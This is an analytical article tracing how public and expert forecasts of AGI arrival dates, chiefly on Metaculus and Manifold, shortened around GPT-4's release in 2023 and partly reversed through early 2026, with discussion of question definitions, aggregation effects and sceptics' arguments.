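# How AGI forecasts shortened around GPT-4's release in 2023, and how far they moved back

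## What the AGI questions ask, and where forecasts stood before GPT-4

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could handle most of the intellectual tasks people can, rather than one narrow job. Researchers disagree about its precise definition and about when such a system might arrive. OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and within weeks the dates in the most widely quoted public forecasts of AGI were about two decades earlier than they had been a year before. Part of that shift had reversed by the end of 2025, but the dates moved earlier again during 2026. How much of this GPT-4 can explain depends on which events forecasters were trying to date and how far their forecasts had already moved before its release.

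### How Metaculus and Manifold produce a date

Most of the forecasts come from Metaculus, a website founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Users submit probabilities and receive scores when a question resolves. Until then, Metaculus combines their current forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

On a question about a date, each user spreads probability over a range of years. The median is the date by which the combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance of happening. The interquartile range runs from the 25% date to the 75% date, and a wider range means the crowd is less sure. On the harder of the site's two main AGI questions, the median on 20 April 2022 was 2045 and the interquartile range was 2032 to 2067, according to figures a commenter posted in reply to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers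 in mind for the super-short AGI timelines…* (2022).

Time remaining is the median date minus the date of the reading. If the median date stays the same for a year, the time remaining shrinks by a year, even though no one has changed their mind. Someone who gives AGI the same chance of arriving in every future year will always have the same time remaining, so their median date will move a year later each year even if they learn nothing new.

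Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a small group of forecasters can move the community prediction substantially. It ranks forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with *N* forecasters, roughly √N new forecasts are enough for a substantial move, or fewer than 20 people on a question with 350 forecasters.

Manifold is a prediction market that runs on mana, a play currency that Manifold gives to new users and does not convert to cash. Traders buy shares in an outcome when they think its probability is too low, and their bets set the displayed probability. They can profit by selling before the question resolves, so they have reason to anticipate other traders as well as the event. Metaculus users buy no shares and stake no money, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. They compete for leaderboard places, medals and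 tournament prizes.

The two sites' headline figures can also be different statistics. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year in which an AI system could pass a demanding Turing test, at one point displayed "2031 expected". A trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029, got 62%, and asked how the median could be later than 2029. The median was indeed no later than 2029, and another trader replied that the display showed a weighted sum, in other words the mean. A mean multiplies each year by its probability, so a small chance of a distant year can raise it a lot. If the 62% centred on 2027, the remaining 38% would need to average only about 2037 to bring the mean to 2031. The market's description nonetheless gave its purpose as finding the community's median prediction.

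### The two Metaculus questions

The weak AGI question opened in January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its text, which requires a single system to meet four tests, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots in which judges try to tell programs from people.
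- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense resolves, such as "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams, although other mathematics problems are allowed.
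- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The strong AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020. It asks only that some humans could complete each task, and the tasks are much harder. Manifold's market of the same name copies the criteria that applied in 2022:

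- The system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or an equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled across many academic subjects, with no subject below 75%.
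- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one attempt at each.

Metaculus later made the MMLU test easier. The blog Forecasting AI Futures still listed the 75% floor in early 2025, but a February 2026 copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* contains only the 90% average. The change probably had little effect on the forecasts, since robotics and programming looked like the harder requirements by then.

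Both questions require the system to be "unified", meaning integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to report its progress and name objects while it plays the game or builds the car. A bundle of specialised programs does not count, so neither question resolves if a language model passes the SAT and a separate game-playing agent clears *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A public demonstration can settle either question, and so can a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. Disputes over the weak question go to a majority vote of its author and two AI experts, and such a vote is a third way to resolve the strong question. The date that counts is the day the system was first publicly described, even if the ruling comes later.

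Neither question requires a system to be able to do a job. When the forecast date for weak AGI fell in April 2022, Ryan Carey warned in a reply to *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) that the question covered "four tasks that are already almost solved" and that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work. A sharp fall in that date could therefore reflect nothing more than expected progress on a few benchmarks.

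### The forecasts from 2020 to early 2023

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* put the early 2020 forecast for weak AGI at 2050, but this is a weak baseline because only about 20 people had forecast by then. One of the replies to Leong's post gives a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a high of 2047 in October 2021. Between those dates, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) described forecasters as expecting AGI between 2035 and 2040. Depending on which month of 2020 is used as the starting point, the forecast had moved earlier by anywhere from about five years to more than twenty by the end of 2022.

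The median forecasts for both questions fell steeply from spring 2022. The Decoder's figures for that spring, just before the drop, were October 2042 for weak AGI and mid-2057 for strong AGI. On 12 April, Leong reported a weak AGI median of 2036, six years earlier than before. The blog New Savanna, in *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), recorded November 2032 on the afternoon of 19 April and June 2032 less than three hours later. In June, Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* recorded medians of October 2028 for weak AGI and April 2038 for strong AGI.

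The forecasts then barely moved. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI as of 31 October 2022, so the strong AGI date was, if anything, slightly later than in June. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Nine days later, New Savanna reported a weak AGI date of 30 October 2027 and concluded that ChatGPT had moved the forecast "not by much", if at all.

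| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | Weak AGI time remaining | Strong AGI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | about 30 years | not yet open | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | about 12 years | – | Reply to Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | about 25 years | – | Reply to Leong |
| Spring 2022, before the fall | October 2042 | over 20 years | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | about 10 years | 2045 | Reply to Gaensbauer |
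| June 2022 | October 2028 | over 6 years | April 2038 | Transpolitica |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 5 to 6 years | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | under 5 years | – | New Savanna |

Shortly after GPT-4's release, The Decoder reported medians of January 2026 for weak AGI and October 2031 for strong AGI. The weak AGI date moved about 17 years earlier between spring 2022 and spring 2023, and about 15 years of that shift had happened by 9 December 2022. The strong AGI date moved about 26 years earlier over the same period, roughly two-thirds of it before ChatGPT's release. GPT-4 may account for a good part of the remaining third of the strong AGI shift, but it cannot account for most of the shift on either question.

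The fall was larger than forecasters expected. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect…* (2020) asked users to predict what date top forecasters would give for the first AGI on that day. When the question closed in late April 2022, the community's answer was May 2035, with an interquartile range that began in May 2031. The question resolved as June 2030, earlier than that range.

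### Explanations for the 2022 fall

Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) linked the April drop to three releases: OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, Google's large language model PaLM, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, whose accompanying paper argued that developers could get better results from the same computing power by training models more efficiently. Alexander found this explanation unsatisfying because none of the three seemed a bigger advance than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E. The past decade had produced four or five things as exciting, yet the forecast time remaining until AGI had halved after this batch.

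As an alternative explanation, Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which members of a close-knit group copy one another's alarm. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong, a forum where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had just published a despairing essay about humanity's chances. The essay contained little new about timelines but deeply affected readers. Alexander did not claim to know whether such moods affect forecasts.

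In a reply to Leong's post, Basil Halperin counted 354 forecasters on the weak AGI question, up from 284 a month earlier, and asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or newcomers with shorter timelines had joined. Another commenter said about 60 people had joined within a few days. Under the recency formula, the newest 60 of 354 forecasts carry about four-fifths of the total weight, so the newcomers could have caused most of the drop almost on their own. The published figures do not separate the two groups. The median kept falling as the number of forecasters rose to 497 in June, and it did not rebound afterwards, which makes a passing panic less likely but does not rule out a lasting change in who was forecasting.

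It is also unclear when the break happened. A trend line with a single turning point, fitted to the AGI forecasts, moves later through 2021 and then turns toward earlier dates around December. PaLM, Chinchilla and DALL-E 2 came out too late to have caused that turn, as did Gato, the DeepMind model of May 2022 that could play Atari games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm with one network. Chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers, was starting to attract attention at about the right time. However, the forecasts are noisy enough that some from early 2022 give later dates than some from late 2021, and the turning point changes with the choice of trend line. The dated readings suggest that the forecast gradually moved about five years earlier from October 2021, then about ten years earlier in April 2022. Gato appeared between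 the April change and a further three-year shortening that New Savanna recorded by 19 June, and a single network with many skills is close to meeting the "unified" requirement.

### Superforecasters and the Samotsvety team

Other groups of forecasters gave very different answers in the same months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on short-run questions, and 89 experts debated long-run risks over four months. Their forecasts closed on 31 October. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. The five AI specialists who answered gave 9% and 46%.

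The tournament's AGI question depended on one philosopher's verdict, while Metaculus used four test results, and that difference could explain part of the gap between their forecasts. It cannot explain all of it, because the tournament also asked for the date of "advanced AI", a unified system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions across many fields, does well on APPS and learns *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is harder than weak AGI but easier than strong AGI, which also requires assembling a model car. A group that agreed with Metaculus would have answered between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and they gave only a 5% chance of it happening before 2035. Even for the harder strong AGI question, the research group Epoch AI recorded a Metaculus probability of 29% by 2030 on 11 October 2022.

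The superforecasters' answers were also hard to reconcile. A follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023 defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, less than they had given Bostrom's affirmation by 2050. They earned their reputation mostly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions, so it offers limited support for a forecast about 2060.

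Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong results in competitions, made forecasts close to those on Metaculus. Eight members submitted forecasts on 21 January 2023, after ChatGPT's release and seven weeks before GPT-4's. On average, Samotsvety (2023) gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. That opponent is tougher than the one in either Metaculus question, but the definition includes no robotics test or benchmark score. The team also told its members to read the definition "in spirit" rather than literally.

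The eight members' median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060. The team published the mean, 2041, which is later than the median of 2038 because two members gave late dates. Epoch AI fitted a curve to each of the eight forecasts, pooled the odds, and got a median of 2043.

Samotsvety had also shortened its timelines before GPT-4. Its previous published estimate, from 2022, was a 32% chance of AGI within twenty years. The team said its forecast changed because it had spent more time on the arguments, had moved from historical base rates towards thinking about AI progress year by year, and had spent long hours with the newest systems.

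## Spring 2023: crowds and researchers expect AGI sooner

GPT-4 did well on several of the written tests that the Metaculus questions use. In *GPT-4*, a summary posted on LessWrong the day after the release, Robert_AIZI (2023) listed scores of 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT and at least 4 out of 5 on thirteen Advanced Placement exams. OpenAI's technical report gave a score of 700 out of 800 on the SAT's mathematics section, around the 89th percentile, where the weak AGI question requires the 75th. OpenAI also reported 87.5% on a set of Winograd schemas, just short of the 90% the weak question requires, and an average of 86.4% on MMLU, where the strong question requires 90%.

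These results did not settle either question. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's training, so outsiders could not check whether the training data met the weak question's limit on SAT exams. That question also requires a model to accept images, which GPT-4 could do, but OpenAI did not offer the feature to the public at first. OpenAI published no results for *Montezuma's Revenge* or robotic assembly.

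On 22 March, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. When a reader of a post about Metaculus asked why anyone was still forecasting "weak" AGI, Erich Grunewald cited the four tests in the forecasting question.

### Crowd forecasts around the release

That post was Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. Published on 24 March, ten days after the release, it put weak AGI a little over two years away and strong AGI about ten, so around mid-2025 and 2033. The Decoder gave medians of January 2026 for weak AGI and October 2031 for strong AGI. These date from 22 March or later, because the article mentions Microsoft's view of GPT-4. Its weak AGI date is about half a year later than Leong's, and its strong AGI date is a year or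 more earlier. These differences probably mean little, because Leong's figures are rounded and the weak AGI question had 747 forecasters, so about 27 new forecasts could move its median noticeably.

The nearest earlier forecast for weak AGI, made nine days after ChatGPT's release, was 30 October 2027. The nearest for strong AGI, made a month before the release, was 2040. By late March, the weak AGI date had moved about two years earlier and the strong AGI date about seven. Both intervals include the February launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and the strong AGI interval also includes ChatGPT's release. The Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4, but Microsoft confirmed this only after OpenAI announced the model. Forecasters could therefore try a version of GPT-4 for about five weeks before they knew what it was. Comparing forecasts from 13 and 15 March, the days before and after the announcement, would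 miss any effect this had.

Within days of GPT-4's release, LessWrong user hold_my_fish compared forecasts on six Metaculus questions from before and after it. Robert_AIZI noted in reply that four of the six had moved towards earlier dates. Because hold_my_fish chose the questions and read the values off graphs by eye, this is only weak evidence that the release itself moved forecasts.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay in *Asterisk*, Scott Alexander judged that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had much effect on the forecast date for weak AGI, which had stayed about the same since its drop in April 2022. A two-year move is barely visible next to that drop, but it is large relative to the time remaining, which fell from just under five years in December to between two and three in spring. Only about four months of that decrease came from the passing of time.

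GPT-4's release could have led many people to revise their forecasts without telling them much they could not already have known. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI employee whom Alexander quotes, observed that people often revise their forecasts after thinking through the arguments again, and that "splashy events" prompt them to do so. He had gone about two years without forecasting on the question before returning to it in spring 2022.

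The crowd's forecasts were also inconsistent. Christopher King pointed out in reply to Leong that forecasters on another Metaculus question expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weak AGI. Adding that to Leong's weak AGI date puts superintelligence at roughly the start of 2029, about four years before the crowd expected a system that could pass the strong AGI tests. A gap that large is hard to explain by different people having answered each question, or by the fact that medians from separate questions do not add up exactly.

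### Extrapolating the fall

Gabriel Mukobi, also replying to Leong, fitted a straight line to the history of the strong AGI median and found that the median date had moved 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. Mukobi extended the line to the point where the predicted date would equal the date of the prediction, which was 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the forecasts from 2022 onwards moved 16 years earlier per year and reached that point on 31 October 2023.

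If the median date falls by *b* years per year while the calendar advances by one, the time remaining shrinks by *b* + 1 years per year. A fitted line with *R* years remaining therefore reaches zero after *R*/(*b* + 1) years. Mukobi's results imply that the line fitted to all the data was near 2040 on 24 March 2023, although the actual median was about 2033. The line fitted to data from 2022 onwards was at 2033 or 2034, which matches the actual median. This second line fits the March level better, but its slope is not necessarily a better guide to the future.

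The two answers differ because the median date had moved later through 2021 before it fell. A line fitted to the whole period averages the rise and the fall, while a line that starts in 2022, near the peak, covers almost only the fall. Even downloading the data again changed the first result, from a slope of 6.5 and a date in June 2025 to a slope of 5.5 and a date in October.

Another commenter, dsj, saw one steep revision in early 2022 followed by a fairly flat but noisy stretch. If so, fitting a straight line would misrepresent a single revision as a continuing trend. The strong AGI date fits this description from June to October 2022, when it stayed around 2038 to 2040, but not over the following five months, when it moved to about 2033.

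The extrapolation also fails for any choice of window, because the trend must slow before the median reaches the present date unless AGI arrives. A median equal to today's date means a 50% chance that the event has already happened. Both Metaculus questions concern a publicly known system, so forecasters who can see that no such system exists cannot reasonably give that answer.

### Whether forecasters should have moved sooner

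A steady trend in forecasts is awkward for forecasters, because a consistent forecaster should not expect to revise a probability in a known direction. Suppose someone waiting for a new model gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. They think the model is equally likely to impress or disappoint them, and that an impressive one would raise their estimate to 40%. A disappointing one must then lower it to 20%, so that the two possible estimates average 30%. If they expect to say 40% either way, they should say 40% now.

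This rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date, but it doesn't always hold for a median date. Someone with a 45% chance of learning that AGI will arrive in 2030 and a 55% chance of learning that it will arrive in 2080 has a median of 2080 today, but the average of their possible later medians is about 2057. An expected move in the median therefore doesn't prove a mistake, although a long run of moves in one direction is a reason to suspect that forecasters are reacting to news too slowly.

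LessWrong users argued that people who had used GPT-3 in 2020 could have foreseen GPT-4 and should have shortened their timelines then, a criticism they summarized as "update all the way". The writer Gwern Branwen made the related observation that GPT-4 looked like the obvious follow-up to GPT-3 that someone might have predicted in May 2020.

An anonymous commenter replied to Leong that most people had no such access. Before the public releases, the commenter argued, AGI news was as breathless as promotion for crypto scams, and people had to use GPT-4 themselves to tell it apart from IBM's Watson, which had failed to live up to its publicity. For these people the evidence was only a few months old. This is a good defence of newcomers who revised their forecasts late, but a weaker one of regular Metaculus forecasters who had followed the field since GPT-3.

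Some of those regulars argued that expected results are still informative. One of them, Tenobrus, defended the 2022 revision to other Metaculus users by arguing that Google's PaLM had confirmed a predicted scaling law and so removed uncertainty. That is correct, but justifies only a limited change. If a forecaster already thought the law had an 80% chance of holding, confirmation can raise the probability of AGI by a given date by at most a quarter, for example from 30% to 37.5%. A much larger revision requires either a surprising result or an admission that the earlier forecast was poorly thought out.

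Forecasters also seem at times to have overreacted in both directions rather than updated slowly. Alexander complained that users had cut 20 years from the weak AGI date after GPT-3, restored 15 of them "for approximately no reason", and then moved the date even earlier than before. The number of forecasters on the weak question had also grown by half since June 2022, to 747, so newcomers may again account for part of the trend.

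Traders in a financial market would profit from a predictable trend, and their trades would remove it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish rely on this reasoning when they infer AI timelines from bond prices, but they say it does not hold for Metaculus or Manifold. A Metaculus user who spots a trend can enter an earlier date, but this adds only one forecast to several hundred.

### Manifold's markets on GPT-4

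Manifold's traders had mixed success predicting GPT-4, according to *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a review by one of the site's employees. At the end of 2022 they expected an early release, but they became less confident in the new year. Prices jumped on 9 March, when Andreas Braun, a chief technology officer at Microsoft Germany, said the release was imminent. The market on whether the Bing chatbot was already running GPT-4 stayed at 50–60%, although the answer was yes.

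Some traders claimed to have inside information. The employee had met several of them at social events, including one who had bet everything on a particular release date and lost because of delays. Well-informed traders can make a market more accurate, but a price moved by their bets is weak evidence of what the wider crowd believes.

The traders were most clearly wrong about a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original puzzle, a game-show host knowingly opens a losing door, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining one. In the "Monty Fall" variant, the host opens the door by accident, and switching no longer helps. Traders grew steadily more confident that GPT-4 would solve this variant, partly because Bing had solved it in its "precise" mode. GPT-4 got it wrong, although one user found that it corrected itself every time it was asked whether it was sure.

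These markets were about GPT-4's release date and abilities. They cannot show whether its release changed anyone's AGI date.

### Researchers who changed their estimates

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told CBS in an interview broadcast in late March 2023 that he had until recently thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but now thought it might be 20 years or less. On 3 May, shortly after he left Google, he wrote on Twitter that he predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". His main reason was that GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as the brain, which suggested to him that its learning method might be better than the brain's. Copies of a digital model can also share what each learns.

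Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, explained in April why he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He said he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, and cited an unexpected acceleration in AI. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. Neither he nor Hinton had published a probability distribution beforehand, so any measure of how far their views moved depends on their memory of what they used to think.

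Matthew Barnett's change of mind is much better documented, because he had put money on his earlier view. In April 2022, he and Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet that AI would reach at most one of seven milestones, either by the start of 2026 at even odds or by 2030 at 3:1 odds in their favour, and two people accepted. The milestones included a score above 80% on every MMLU subject, a score above 90% on the MATH set of competition mathematics problems, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could reliably unload a dishwasher.

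Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, but he had already said in November 2022 that he would probably lose. He set out his reasons on 5 December in *Updating my AI timelines*. Experience with language models, including ChatGPT, had convinced him that long chains of reasoning were a weaker barrier than he had believed. He had also built a forecasting model with a median of 2037 and noticed almost everyone around him shortening their timelines. He attributed the change to his own earlier ignorance, not to major new capabilities in ChatGPT's underlying model.

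GPT-4 had not clearly met any of the milestones either. Its 86.4% on MMLU was an average over 57 subjects, while the bet required more than 80% on each. Barnett conceded because he had re-examined the milestones and found most of them too easy. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed little mathematical insight, and existing trends in MMLU scores and computing power were enough to lose him the bet. He still thought he had been right about the dishwasher milestone. Tamay Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December.

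In December 2022, Barnett's median forecast for transformative AI was 2047, and he kept that date after conceding. He defined transformative AI as annual world economic growth above 30% or something comparable. When a reader urged him to shorten his forecast, he replied that the answer depended on the definition. His median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over the previous two years if AGI meant very high scores on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant a radical transformation of the human condition.

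### The sceptics' reasons

On 26 March a commenter called titotal replied to Leong that there would be no AGI in the next ten years. The commenter expected a bubble like the dot-com boom, which would deflate once people found that deep learning struggled without enormous datasets and failed to take hold where errors cause serious damage, as with self-driving cars. The commenter thought AGI was at least decades away and would need conceptual breakthroughs or several orders of magnitude more computing power. The ten-year forecast was less at odds with Metaculus than it sounded, because forecasters there had a median of ten years for strong AGI and so gave about a 50% chance of not having it by then. The main disagreement was about weak AGI and about what would follow if the ten years passed without AGI.

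Other sceptics doubted that GPT-4 showed any acceleration. hold_my_fish, who had compared the Metaculus graphs, pointed out that OpenAI took one year to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the two steps were about equally large, progress had slowed to a third of its earlier pace. Robert_AIZI replied that the result depends on what one measures. On the American bar exam, for example, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile and its predecessor around the 10th, which looks like a speed-up. He also admitted that he had based his claim of undiminished progress on his own shrinking estimate of the years left until AGI, which makes the claim circular as evidence for shorter timelines.

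Guy Raveh objected that Metaculus was no better than chance on such questions. Vasco Grilo supplied Brier scores that partly supported this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On AI questions a year before they resolved, the community prediction scored 0.254, compared with 0.145 across all topics. The AI score covers only 13 yes-or-no questions, too few to justify dismissing the AGI forecasts, but it gives little reason to trust them.

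The economic case for longer timelines came from interest rates. People who expect to become much richer or die soon have less reason to save, and lower saving pushes interest rates up. Chow and colleagues use the standard formula *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, *σ* is how much they want to even out consumption over time, and *g* is economic growth. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

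Their fuller model allows for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive and whether it will kill everyone. In it, a 50% chance of arrival by 2032 would raise the 30-year real rate by 6.5 percentage points. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so investors did not think arrival by 2032 was nearly that likely. The three concluded that either long timelines were right, or the market was badly wrong and people with short timelines could make a lot of money.

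The 2032 scenario is close to the strong AGI median of spring 2023, but they forecast different events. A system could pass exams and assemble a model car without bringing 30% growth, and Barnett's two sets of dates show how far apart a well-informed person might place those events. Low interest rates are therefore stronger evidence against an imminent economic transformation than against either Metaculus date.

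### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed a much broader group. In summer 2022, about 740 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, responded to their survey (a 17% response rate). In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at any of six leading venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024).

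Both surveys covered "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047, 13 years earlier, in the 2023 survey. Respondents asked when machines could fully automate every occupation gave much later dates, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. A commenter on *When do experts think human-level AI will be created* pointed out the 69-year gap between the two 2023 forecasts. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were influenced by the wording.

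The 13-year fall is still striking because the forecast had barely moved between 2016, when Grace's first survey put high-level machine intelligence at 2061, and 2022. The 2022 survey came after PaLM and Gato, two models that many Metaculus users cited for their own large revision, so whatever persuaded the wider research community seems to have happened later, between summer 2022 and October 2023.

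GPT-4 was only one possible cause of the 13-year change between the two surveys. ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot and several competing models also appeared in that period, and Hinton and Bengio issued their warnings. The 2023 survey also drew its sample from more venues, and its respondents were largely different people. The two surveys are not enough to determine how much each of these factors contributed. Isolating GPT-4's effect even roughly would have required one survey in early March 2023 and another a few weeks later.

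Some of the change was probably overdue. The 2022 respondents expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten a past champion in 2019. Alexander reports that ChatGPT reached five of the survey's milestones about three months after the survey ended, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. By October 2023, anyone online could see that those estimates had been wrong.

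## From mid-2023 to January 2026: part of the shift is undone

After spring 2023 the two Metaculus dates stopped moving together. The weak AGI date drifted later until March 2026. The strong AGI date ended 2024 almost where it had been just after GPT-4's release, then moved about two years further into the future during 2025.

Most of the figures below come from two Metaculus question pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and its counterpart for strong AGI. Two more come from Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), and one from *Forecasting AGI*, a February 2025 post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures.

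| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | Weak AGI time remaining | Strong AGI median | Strong AGI time remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 2.8 years | October 2031 | 8.5 years | The Decoder |
| Around the end of 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 1.9 years | 1 January 2032 | 7 years | Metaculus (weak, strong) |
| Start of 2025 | – | – | July 2031 | 6.5 years | Wiblin |
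| 4 February 2025 | – | – | mid-2030 | 5.4 years | *Forecasting AGI* |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 years | 2033 | about 8 years | Metaculus (weak), *When do experts think human-level AI will be created* (strong) |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2 years | June 2033 | 7.6 years | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | – | – | November 2033 | 7.8 years | Wiblin |
| March 2026 | about April 2028 | 2.1 years | – | – | Metaculus |

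Few readings survive from the first part of this period. On 29 January 2024, AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* put the dates on the sites it covered, including Metaculus, between 2031 and 2038. Ten months after GPT-4's release, the strong AGI date was therefore still no earlier than 2031. By the end of 2024, its net change since spring 2023 was about three months.

### How much of the fall forecasters reversed

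How much of the shift was undone depends on the starting point used to measure it. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, the weak AGI date moved almost 17 years earlier. By March 2026 it had moved back a little over two years, or about 13% of the shift. The strong AGI date had moved almost 26 years earlier, and by January 2026 it had moved back about two years, or 8%.

The weak AGI forecast returned to its October 2022 median of 2028, and was about April 2028 in March 2026. The date forecast at the end of October 2025 was within two weeks of the one forecast nine days after ChatGPT's release. The strong AGI forecast had moved nine years earlier since October 2022, and then moved back by only about two years. Even that may be an overestimate, because Leong gave a rounded figure of about 2033 for late March 2023, which would make the later move well under a year.

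Even when a forecast returns to an earlier date, the expected wait is shorter than before because time has passed. In October 2022, the median forecast for weak AGI was 2028, which was five to six years away. In March 2026, the forecast was nearly the same date, but it was only two years away. The expected wait for strong AGI fell from about 8.5 years in spring 2023 to 7.8 in January 2026, even though the forecast date moved later.

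### How a median moves when AGI does not arrive

Some of the drift to later dates would have happened even if forecasters hadn't changed their minds, because with a constant yearly chance of AGI, the median date moves one year later each year. A median 8.5 years away corresponds to a chance of about 7.8% a year, since 0.922^8.5 is about one half. If forecasters had kept to that chance, the October 2031 date of spring 2023 would have become about July 2034 by January 2026. The actual date was November 2033, about eight months earlier than a constant chance implies, so forecasters became slightly more optimistic about the speed of AI over the whole period.

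The weak AGI date followed this pattern closely from the end of 2024. It moved about 16 months later in roughly 15 months, and the time remaining stayed near two years throughout.

The strong AGI date moved much too fast in 2025 for the same explanation to account for it. It went from July 2031 at the start of the year to November 2033 in January 2026, a shift of more than two years in about one. Measured from the February 2025 reading, the shift was more than three years. In February 2026, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, found that the forecast date for a 25% chance of AGI had also moved two years later in a year.

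A constant yearly chance is a simplification. The median moves later more quickly when a forecast puts a lot of probability on the next few years and they pass without AGI. If the forecast gave probability *p* to the period that passed, 1 − *p* remains. Half of that remainder lies before the new median, so the new median is the date by which the original forecast gave AGI a probability of *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or (1 + *p*)/2.

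In February 2025, the strong AGI forecast gave a 25% chance by 28 December 2026, 50% by mid-2030 and 75% by March 2039. By July, the reported median was 2033, at least two and a half years later. Five months without strong AGI would account for some of that delay. If the first 25% was spread evenly, about 6% fell before mid-July 2025, and ruling it out would move the median to the old 53% date. That date was about a year after the old median if the probability between mid-2030 and March 2039 was also spread evenly, which probably overstates the gap. Most of the move therefore had another cause.

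### Manifold in 2024 and 2025

Manifold's traders also lowered their odds of early AGI in early 2025. In January 2024, AI Impacts knew of only two Manifold markets on the year AGI would arrive, both with few bettors. A year later, the site had a series of markets on whether AGI would arrive before each coming year. In these markets, AGI means a system that can perform any intellectual task a person can, with no robotics test. According to *Forecasting AGI*, traders in early February 2025 gave a 14% chance before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. By early April, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* listed 4%, 25% and 50% for the same dates.

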